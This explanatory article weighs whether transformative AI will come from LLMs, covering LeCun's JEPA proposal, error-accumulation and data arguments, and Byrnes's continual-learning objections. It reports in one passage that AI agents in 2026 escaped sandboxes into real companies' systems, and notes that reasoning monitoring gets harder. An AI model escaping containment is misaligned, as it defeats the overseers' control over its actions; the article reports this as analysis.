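# Forecasts of whether transformative AI will descend from large language models

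## What counts as descending from a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to be useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Researchers disagree about whether such models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work, or to transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

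Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, dismissed the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS" in an April 2026 lecture (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Five months later, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed his company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He was talking about a system with an LLM at its core. The two men disagree, but they also mean different things by "LLM" and "AGI", so those terms need to be defined first.

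### How developers build a language model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. A program splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, to reduce the penalty −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), where x_t is the token that actually came next. The penalty is larger when the network gave that token a lower probability. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017 in which each position in the text uses information from the others through a mechanism called attention. To generate text, the system picks a token using its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

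The method suits language because the list of possible next words is finite, as LeCun and Manyika discuss in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). LeCun points out that nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video.

Today's LLMs take in more than text, though not always directly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the model Brockman had in mind, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. It also describes Astra as a "text-output model", and much of the audio and video entered training as transcripts, captions and other text.

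Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model produces many answers to a problem, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When people do the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A computer can run programs and check mathematical proofs, so for these tasks developers can repeat the cycle at great scale with no human involved. Much of this training rewards models that first write out their reasoning step by step, which is called chain of thought.

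Engineers surround the trained model with ordinary software, called tools and scaffolding or a harness, which lets it run code, search, keep notes and work in repeated steps. The harness can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize, an organisation that measures how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills, tests them on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Both runs used the same weights and reasoning setting. A claim that LLMs cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

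### World models and continual learning

Critics of LLMs most often name two missing abilities, and both terms have loose edges.

LeCun describes a world model as a function f that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action: s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t). A system with a good f can plan. Before acting, it searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a target state.

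Other researchers use the term "world model" differently. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Some researchers mean an internal representation used to understand the present situation, and others mean a system that simulates what happens next. The team prefers the first meaning and treats prediction as a way to test understanding. Roboticists tend to be stricter about actions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a system that only generates plausible video as a world model, because a robot needs to predict what its own movement will change.

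Whether LLMs have world models depends partly on the definition. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. ARC Prize calls these notes "compact symbolic world models". In a separate setup that let it execute code, Astra built models of the game state, planners, and, in one maze game, a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Those programs meet LeCun's functional definition. But he has in mind a predictor that a network learns from noisy sensory data, which is very different from a set of rules for a small deterministic game.

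Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience in use, as opposed to training once and then freezing the weights. Researchers long treated it as the problem of learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by a Berkeley-led team, defines it more broadly, as becoming more competent as the world changes. It sorts methods by whether they store new knowledge in the text the model reads, in an external memory, or in the weights.

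Commercial systems already do some of this with text. Inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes that outlast its context window (the text it can take in at one time) and can search the windows it has already filled, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that the ideal technique "actually changes the model over time", and that nobody had worked out how to do this. One attempt, *In-Cell Learning* (2026), presents language models that update their own weights after release while the file the developer shipped stays the same.

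### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI differ widely in how much they require. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Fast Company Middle East. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring it with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Hassabis's definition is the most demanding of the four, requiring AGI to match everything the human brain has shown it can do, including Einstein's theory-making and Mozart's music, and to have the physical skill of an athlete.

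Because these definitions set such different bars, people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Brockman came close to declaring that AGI had arrived with Astra. The same model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of ARC Prize's levels, but ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to this whole family of definitions. It argues that human cognition is specialised, so matching it would not make a machine general, and recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

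The term "transformative AI" avoids part of this dispute because it refers to effects on the world, while AGI refers to abilities. Karnofsky (2016) introduced it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that automated most research and office work but could not ride a bicycle would fail Hassabis's test, yet it might still be transformative. Passing the test would not guarantee a large effect either, since a system that passed might change very little if it were extremely expensive.

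### Five versions of the question

"LLMs will lead to AGI" can mean at least five different things, and whether it is true can depend on the kind of system meant.

| Version | What the system consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A larger pretrained transformer, alone | GPT-3, as OpenAI first offered it in 2020 |
| 2 | A transformer LLM plus RL, tools and scaffolding | GPT-6 Astra working in Codex; Claude Fable 5.2 directing other copies of itself |
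| 3 | A token-predicting network with changed internals, such as non-attention layers or weights that update in use | The self-updating models of *In-Cell Learning* |
| 4 | An LLM as one part, with something else that plans or learns | AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM proposes programs and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them |
| 5 | No language model at all | A world model built on JEPA, LeCun's design, which predicts abstract representations instead of words or pixels |

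The leading commercial systems belong to version 2 and differ greatly from version 1. Anthropic still calls Fable 5 a "large language model" in its documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5's successor can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Doubts that pretraining alone will reach AGI therefore have little bearing on the systems that companies now sell.

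People often conflate LLMs with the pretraining used to build them. In the comments on *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, one user cited a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Another replied, "he said pre-training has plateaued, not LLMs." Others asked whether models that handle images count, and whether an agent with coded memory does. The market resolves to yes only if some architecture would "unambiguously" count as both an LLM and AGI, which would exclude many of the systems bettors have in mind.

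The border between versions 2 and 4 is the hardest to draw. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised pure deep learning for decades, classes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a hybrid. His *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* cites leaked source code containing a 3,167-line file, much of it one large conditional with 486 branch points. Marcus considers this classical symbolic AI and a vindication of his view that neural networks need it. But much software consists of conditionals, and by this standard almost any LLM that does useful work would count as a hybrid.

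The rules of another market, Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models*, contain a better test. They allow other models to help as long as "the decision making and problem solving" goes through the LLM. By that test Claude Code is version 2, since the LLM chooses each next step and the surrounding code carries it out. AlphaEvolve is version 4, because an algorithm outside the LLM selects which ideas to keep.

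Three well-known speakers fit on the table as follows.

- LeCun rejects versions 1 and 2 and is building the technology of version 5, though he expects language to remain as "an interface to a system that thinks", as he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, and that would make the finished machine version 4.
- Hassabis is sure that large foundation models will be either a key component of AGI or the only one, and leans towards needing one or two further big innovations, which points to version 3 or 4 without excluding 2.
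- Marcus rejects version 1 and argues for version 4, where he also files the agents that most people would put under version 2.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree substantively about which part of the machine will do the thinking, whereas Marcus and the admirers of Claude Code agree that it works, and much of their quarrel is over what to call it. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun criticizes a "pure LLM" and says that LLMs which search among many candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". That could be read as leaving room for version 2, but he ruled this out by answering "Absolutely no" when Gamble asked whether the models we have today will take us to human-level intelligence.

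### Common ancestors and authorship

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in May 2026 that the yes-or-no question is the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI systems on an evolutionary tree whose branching points are landmark discoveries: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Today's chatbots share a very recent common ancestor with one another and a remote one with everything else that descends from the perceptron. Alexander then asks which common ancestor AGI and LLMs will share. He places LeCun's AGI on a branch that leaves the line after deep learning and before the LLM. Marcus's combines deep learning with something else. (Alexander goes on to estimate how long each kind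 of replacement would take to arrive, which is a separate argument.)

The family tree turns a dispute over a label into a question of degree, and it shows that even LeCun's alternative would be a fairly close relative of ChatGPT. It fits some of the table badly because its branches cannot merge, while engineers can combine lineages. AlphaEvolve, for example, descends from both LLMs and the much older field of evolutionary algorithms. A version 3 network might also replace the transformer, the landmark of 2017, with another kind of layer but keep every later training method. Judging by the last shared landmark would then make it look more distant from ChatGPT than it is.

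The tree also leaves out who designs the successor. LLMs might do much of the research that produces it, whatever its architecture, and this is descent by authorship. An LLM could fall short of AGI and still be good enough at machine-learning research to find the design that replaces it. LeCun would then be right that AGI will not be an LLM but wrong to call LLMs a dead end, because the investment in them would have paid for the discovery.

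LLMs already help to make more LLMs, though this is weaker than inventing a different kind of system. According to Axios, Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training data. Anthropic limits Claude's help with building frontier LLMs because of "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", according to a passage from the Fable 5 system card that a reader copied into Hacker News' *System Card* thread. The concept of descent is also vague, since every modern technology owes something to earlier software, and nobody has fixed how large a share of the research would count as authorship.

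This matters in practice to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, because some of their main methods assume something like an LLM. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out, and already finds Astra's harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic trains its models towards a character set out in its written constitution, and measures their "constitutional adherence". A version 5 machine that planned by searching through abstract numerical states might leave no sentences to read. Version 3 raises a different problem, which *In-Cell Learning* calls "loss of certification". Every safety review and test report refers to one particular set of weights, and a model that goes on learning no longer has those weights.

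## LeCun's case for systems that plan with a learned model of the world

The best-known proposal for replacing LLMs is LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), published five months before ChatGPT. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it a position paper and wrote that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas. Engineers, for example, have steered machines with predictive models since the 1950s. The paper proposed a way to combine these ideas in one system and train its parts.

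LeCun's argument starts from the observation that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down for a bend. He attributes the difference to the teenager's existing model of how objects move, which lets the teenager foresee a skid without trying it. Infants build that model mostly by watching and partly by experiment. LeCun told Manyika that eight-month-olds in highchairs systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall, and that a helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned.

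LLMs learn by predicting text. LeCun has three main arguments that this cannot lead to human-level intelligence: errors pile up over a long answer, text contains too little data, and predicting raw detail is a poor way to learn about the physical world.

### Errors that accumulate

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token from the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun pictures every possible answer as a path through a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. Suppose that each token has the same probability e of leaving the correct branches, independently of the others, and that no later token can return to them. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

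P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a model write ten times as much with the same reliability, so the formula gives the error rate a model needs for an answer of a given length, not a fixed limit on length.

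The argument assumes more than independence. The chance of a correct answer is always a product, (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n), where e_t is the chance of going wrong at token t after getting everything right so far. The product shrinks as the table shows only if e_t stays about the same throughout and errors are final, and neither condition holds in general.

Many tokens, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a name, involve no real decision. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, it comes out right 82% of the time.

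A model that writes out its reasoning can also notice an error and go back to fix it, and if only the final answer counts, a corrected error does no harm. Let e be the chance, at each token, that a model on track goes wrong, and r the chance that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track settles at r/(r + e). If e is 1% and r is 10%, that is 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. These rates are only illustrative. If a model cannot tell that it has gone wrong, r is near zero, and the chance of a correct answer again falls towards zero with length, as LeCun argues.

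An outside check helps even more. Suppose a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time and writes a 1,000-token program in blocks of 100 tokens, each of which can be tested separately. A block is right 37% of the time, so the model needs an average of about 2.7 attempts per block, or about 2,700 tokens in total. If only the finished program could be tested, the model would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens.

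The formula therefore describes version 1, a pretrained transformer writing straight through, fairly well, but it describes version 2 poorly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 works on engineering problems for days, which it could not realistically do if it made uncorrected errors at a rate near 1% per token. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra ran a script that compared its predictions with what had happened.

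LeCun accepts part of this. He told Manyika that when the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, "you can run and check them", so a system can rate itself, but that more often a person has to judge them. The disagreement is then about how much valuable work can be checked easily and reliably. LeCun was still making his argument in January 2026, when he told the New York Times that mistakes pile up as AI systems take on more complex tasks, according to an extract in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026).

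LeCun also objects that an LLM uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question, whereas a system that searches for the best answer can keep searching. But a model that reasons in writing can use more computation on harder problems by generating more tokens. LeCun calls generating many written attempts and picking the best "a very primitive form" of search, and he thinks search should take place among abstract representations rather than strings of words.

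### How much a child sees

The second argument compares quantities of data. In the 2024 slides, LeCun takes an LLM that has trained on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that two million optic-nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes a second:

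16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

The child has received about 58 times as much data as the LLM, which LeCun rounds to 50. His arithmetic is right, including the reading time. He was still making the comparison at a Paris conference in July 2026, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

The doubtful input is the rate of 10 bytes a second per fibre, for which LeCun cites no measurement. The child's total is proportional to this rate, but the child would receive more raw data than the LLM in his comparison even if the rate were far too high. At one byte a second, the child would receive nearly six times as much, and the two would be equal only at about 1.4 bits a second.

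The inference from the amount of data to the amount of learning is much weaker. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 72 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. The text of a physics textbook takes up a megabyte or two and contains the results of centuries of experiments. LeCun also claims, in his third argument, that most sensory detail is unpredictable and that a learner should discard it, so he can't count those bytes as an advantage.

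In LeCun's defence, a learner can use the repetition in the data from one moment to the next to discover that objects persist and move smoothly. But the byte count does not measure how much of this structure the data contain. Children born blind learn to reason and plan without any of these optic-nerve data. They do hear, touch and handle things, so their case is compatible with the view that intelligence needs physical experience.

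Developers can also give a machine more video than any child sees. V-JEPA 2, which Meta built to LeCun's design, trained on over a million hours of video, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, but V-JEPA 2 does not have a four-year-old's command of everyday objects. OpenAI also lists over a million hours of video among Astra's training data, although much of its audio and video was converted to text first. If hours of video were the bottleneck, these models should be further along. The difference probably lies in how a child learns or in the child's ability to act on what it sees, which is closer to LeCun's third argument than to his second.

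### Predicting detail that nobody could predict

When an LLM predicts the next token, it can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might contain 100,000. A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible versions, so no network could list a probability for each one. Most of the detail also can't be known in advance, and LeCun gives the examples of the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond. Early video predictors that had to output a single future produced blurry pictures because they averaged the possibilities. If a car might turn left or right, the average shows a faint car on both roads.

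Some researchers have tried cutting video into patches and treating the patches like words. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," LeCun said to Manyika.

A good reply is that a network can produce samples from a distribution without listing every possible outcome. Diffusion models, for example, learn to remove noise from a corrupted image a little at a time until a plausible image remains. World Labs' *Atlas*, released in September 2026, combines diffusion with a transformer and handles text, images, video and 3D scenes. It generates up to a minute of high-resolution video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions, and World Labs reports that its performance improves with more training compute. One of LeCun's 2024 slides is titled "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images". That is wrong if the test is making convincing images, and LeCun had shown off Emu, Meta's own image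 generator, earlier in the same lecture.

A narrower version of LeCun's argument remains plausible. A network that has to render every leaf uses much of its capacity on leaves, which may be an inefficient way to learn what a planner needs to know. World Labs also wants robots to plan with its models, so researchers can settle the question experimentally by comparing planners that predict pixels with planners that predict something more abstract.

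LeCun grants that the method is "not too much of a problem" for predicting text. The third argument is about the physical world, so it doesn't settle whether version 2 systems could transform the kinds of work people do on computers.

### Predicting representations instead

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), changes what the network predicts. His example in the 2022 paper is a car approaching a fork in the road, where x is a video clip of the car before the fork and y is a clip from a few seconds later.

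1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x into a list of numbers s_x, called a representation. These numbers might describe the car's position, direction and speed.
2. A second encoder turns y into s_y in the same way.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. It can also use a latent variable z, a number or set of numbers standing for whatever x does not reveal. Here z would be 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right.
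4. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)), the distance between the actual and the predicted representation.

Both representations can leave out the trees beside the road. Nobody has to label the trees as irrelevant, because prediction is easier when the encoder leaves out unpredictable details.

LeCun calls the remaining error "energy" and writes it as F(x, y) = min_z D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)). It is low when y is a plausible continuation of x and high otherwise. Unlike probabilities, energies do not have to add up to one over every possible video, so there is no longer any need for an impossible list of them all. Dawid and LeCun develop the mathematics in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023).

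The system can satisfy the training objective without learning anything. If both encoders output all zeros for every input, the prediction is always perfect. Researchers call this collapse. A latent variable z can cause another form of it. If z is big enough to hold a copy of s_y, the predictor can output z and ignore x.

One remedy is to show the system mismatched pairs of x and y and train it to give them high energy. LeCun rejects this because the number of mismatched examples needed may grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He prefers to add terms to the training objective that penalise collapse. His main example is VICReg, which he developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce. It compares the representations of many inputs at once. A variance term penalises any component that barely changes from one input to the next, which rules out the all-zeros solution. A covariance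 term pushes the components to be uncorrelated, so that they cannot all carry the same information. To stop z from supplying all the information needed to predict y, the designer restricts it, for example to a few discrete values. If z can take only K values, at most K futures can have zero energy for each x.

Other methods prevent collapse by training one encoder to match a slowly changing copy of itself. They work well, but LeCun wrote in 2024 that "we don't completely understand why".

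A more serious difficulty is that the encoder keeps information that is predictable, which may not be the information a task requires. LeCun acknowledges that the design of the networks implicitly determines what gets left out. He suggests also training the system to predict some task-relevant quantities, but someone has to know in advance what those are.

### Planning by minimising cost

When the predictor also takes actions as input, it becomes a world model in LeCun's sense, and the system can plan with it. LeCun adds a cost module that scores how undesirable a state is as the sum of two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The designers set the intrinsic cost IC, which training cannot change. For a robot, it might cover damage, dangerous heat or a low battery. The critic TC is a network that learns to estimate future intrinsic cost, so the system does not have to simulate every plan to its end.

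To act, the system goes through a loop:

1. It encodes what its sensors report into a current state.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores those states, and the system adds up the scores.
5. The system changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats the simulation until it finds a cheap plan.
6. It carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

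Because every module is differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and use this to improve all the actions at once instead of trying alternatives at random. For choices between distinct options, such as left or right, it can use tree search, as chess programs do. Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost from data. It can also train a faster network to imitate its plans, much as a new driver's deliberate movements become habits.

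LeCun advised researchers in 2024 to "abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favour of planning with a learned model of the world, and to use RL only when a plan does not produce the predicted result. He objects that RL needs an enormous number of trials. This is a serious problem for robots, whose trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, but it matters much less for code and mathematics, where a computer can easily check attempts.

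For long tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of JEPAs in which the higher levels predict further ahead and in less detail. For example, suppose a person in an office at New York University wants to be in Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris, and the next step in its plan is to be at an airport. Reaching the airport becomes the goal of the level below, whose plan includes taking a taxi, and so on down to the muscle movements of standing up.

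Hierarchical planning is the least finished part of the design, and in 2022 LeCun described it as largely unsolved. He called the configurator, the module that would choose the subgoals, "the most mysterious" part of the proposal, and left open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. Uncertainty makes planning harder still. If each step can turn out in two ways, a 30-step plan has about a billion possible futures, and the system has to decide which to examine. LeCun's 2024 list of current work included training a hierarchical JEPA on "toy planning problems".

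Version 2 systems already use words to divide up long tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, can split a project among more than a thousand subagents. On abstract, multi-step work, LLMs are ahead on the ability that LeCun says they lack. His design has more to offer on short physical tasks. After Meta's researchers adapted V-JEPA 2 with less than 62 hours of robot video, it planned how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories from which it had no training data.

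### Safety by design

In a Paris talk transcribed by Language Log, LeCun says that his systems would be safe "by design", while LLMs depend on fine-tuning. Developers shape an LLM's behaviour with examples and rewards, but a sufficiently unusual prompt may elicit behaviour that the training did not cover. An objective-driven system would choose its actions by minimising a cost function that included guardrails no training could change. It would apply these guardrails to every state it predicted, at each level of its planning hierarchy. Engineers could at least identify the term meant to prevent a given harm, which nobody can do with an LLM's weights.

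But a guardrail can only respond to what the encoder represents. An encoder that learns to leave out unpredictable details might leave out a cat that wanders under the robot's wheels. The planner also searches for the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to find plans whose consequences the world model wrongly predicts to be good. LeCun's 2024 list of unsolved problems includes planning with inaccurate world models.

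Adding the costs together is also risky. Suppose a harmful plan reaches the goal, with a task cost of 0 and a guardrail penalty of 5, while a harmless plan falls short of the goal, with a task cost of 8 and no penalty. The system picks the harmful plan because 5 is less than 8. Designers could make the penalty very large or forbid such plans, but they would still have to turn "do not injure anyone" into a calculation on abstract numbers. LeCun compares the task to making laws, though people find loopholes in laws. He also names learning the cost from examples of behaviour as a research problem, and doing so would bring back some of the dependence on training that he criticises in LLMs.

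In 2026, AI agents broke out of sandboxes, the closed test environments meant to contain them, and into real companies' systems. LeCun told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were badly designed, as Constantin reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026). If LeCun is right, the agents pursued an objective whose consequences the people in charge failed to foresee, and a system built entirely around objectives could fail in the same way. In 2024, his answer to the alignment problem was trial and error in sandboxes.

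### AMI Labs

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), was founded on 15 December 2025 and is based in Paris, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. LeCun is executive chairman. He wanted to continue his research programme from Meta and New York University and to build systems that "understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason", and plan (Fortune, 2025, quoting his announcement).

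In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) repeats LeCun's third argument almost exactly: much sensor data is unpredictable, so its models will learn abstract representations and ignore the unpredictable details. AMI Labs plans to develop these models with companies in fields such as manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients.

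LeCun said in March that AMI would release its first models "quickly", and the company planned to publish papers and open-source some of its technology, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A product for sale is about five years away, according to Wikipedia. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase", but he did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. AMI does not appear to have released a model by late 2026.

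Research on the approach also continues elsewhere. In November, NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described work by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues on a world model that adjusts during planning when the environment differs from the one it was trained in. AMI's funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works. The company has yet to show publicly what its systems can do.

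### What LeCun defends and what he concedes

LeCun's planner is version 5, but the assistant he wants to build around it is version 4. His 2024 slides describe dialogue systems that "plan in representation space" and then use an LLM only to turn the result into text.

In the 2022 paper, LeCun recommends transformers for predicting how objects interact over longer periods, and suggests them for the upper layers of the perception encoder and for the critic. He objects to training networks to generate raw data and to letting them act without searching over predicted outcomes. A successful JEPA could therefore share much of its architecture with today's LLMs.

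LeCun has conceded more to LLMs over time. In 2024 he said they were good for uses such as writing and coding help, but not for "reasoning, planning, math" or using tools. By 2026 he was describing how systems can check their own programs and proofs, and Dina reports that he accepts that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well. He still holds that they cannot plan and will not reach human-level intelligence.

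LeCun's concession about code and mathematics matters a good deal for descent by authorship, because AI research consists largely of those two things. He expects AI to work as "a staff of diligent research assistants" for a long time, with people choosing the problems, and he thinks his goal will take a few conceptual breakthroughs to reach. His arguments are about what the successor will be made of, and they give little reason to think LLMs could not help find those breakthroughs.

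## The argument that language models cannot learn on the job or beyond their data

LeCun's case against LLMs is weakest where a computer can check the work, such as in code and mathematics. Steven Byrnes, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Gary Marcus raise objections that would apply to desk work too. Byrnes and Sutton think a system whose weights never change in use cannot become an expert. Chollet thinks AI companies have mistaken skill for the ability to acquire it, and Marcus thinks neural networks need symbolic machinery.

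### Imitating someone who is learning

Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, set out his argument in March 2026. His examples of real learning include AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from random moves and improved by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a profession. In both cases, experience permanently changes whatever makes the next decision, and later learning builds on earlier learning. Byrnes says that no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, and no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

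Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue against the idea that LLMs pick up the ability to learn by training on text written by people who learn. A deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning system from 2013, learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps by adjusting its weights. A transformer trains to predict every move the Q-network makes. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kinds of play in its training data, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the Q-network would. To keep improving, it would have to use its temporary activations to simulate a different network and millions of updates to that network's weights.

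He grants that this can work over short periods, since research from 2022 suggests that a transformer's activations can mimic a few steps of weight updates. He thinks future LLMs might match what a sealed room of geniuses could do in a minute, but not in a century.

Some experiments seem to show what Byrnes rules out. In "algorithm distillation", researchers train a transformer on the whole record of an RL agent's improvement, and the transformer then improves during a test with no change to its weights. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have copied the agent's final strategy rather than its way of learning. Similarly, someone who has watched a friend work out a video-game boss's weak point can beat the boss quickly. Byrnes proposes ending the training record before the agent stops improving, then checking whether the transformer overtakes the agent. One defender of this research offered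 a graph as proof that a transformer had overtaken the agent it learned from, then agreed that the graph was no evidence either way.

Another commenter built a small recurrent network that imitated a rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it kept learning correctly until round 100. This is a minor counterexample to the absolute claim that a model cannot learn beyond its data, because the slot-machine rule needs only a few running totals, while a Q-network updates all its weights.

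### The linear algebra test

Byrnes also proposes a test in which researchers would train an LLM on data without linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. He predicts that it would fail.

His reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upwards through them while the network computes a token. Layer 4 at one position in the text can therefore never use what layer 7 computed at an earlier position. In linear algebra, eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. If, for illustration, a network needed ten layers to form each concept from the one before, a 100-layer network could build at most ten unfamiliar concepts on top of one another. It would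 start again from layer 1 with the same weights at the next token, whereas a student's brain has already changed by the time they reread a chapter.

One commenter replied that written reasoning gets around this limit. Once the last layer has produced a token, the first layer can read it, so a 100-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. The model could write an explanation of matrices that suits its own early layers, and its activations on reading it would then serve much the same purpose as new weights. Each token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, but 1,000 tokens can carry about two kilobytes, enough for a definition and a few worked examples.

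Byrnes was not persuaded, because he sees the model's explanation as just more textbook material. He doubts that any text could, in a single pass, teach eigenvectors to a network that has never been trained on linear algebra. The disagreement is over whether such a text exists. The commenter thinks RL could train models to find one by rewarding those that write several explanations, identify which ones fail and try others. But the commenter also thinks current models are bad at this and that the process might be extremely inefficient.

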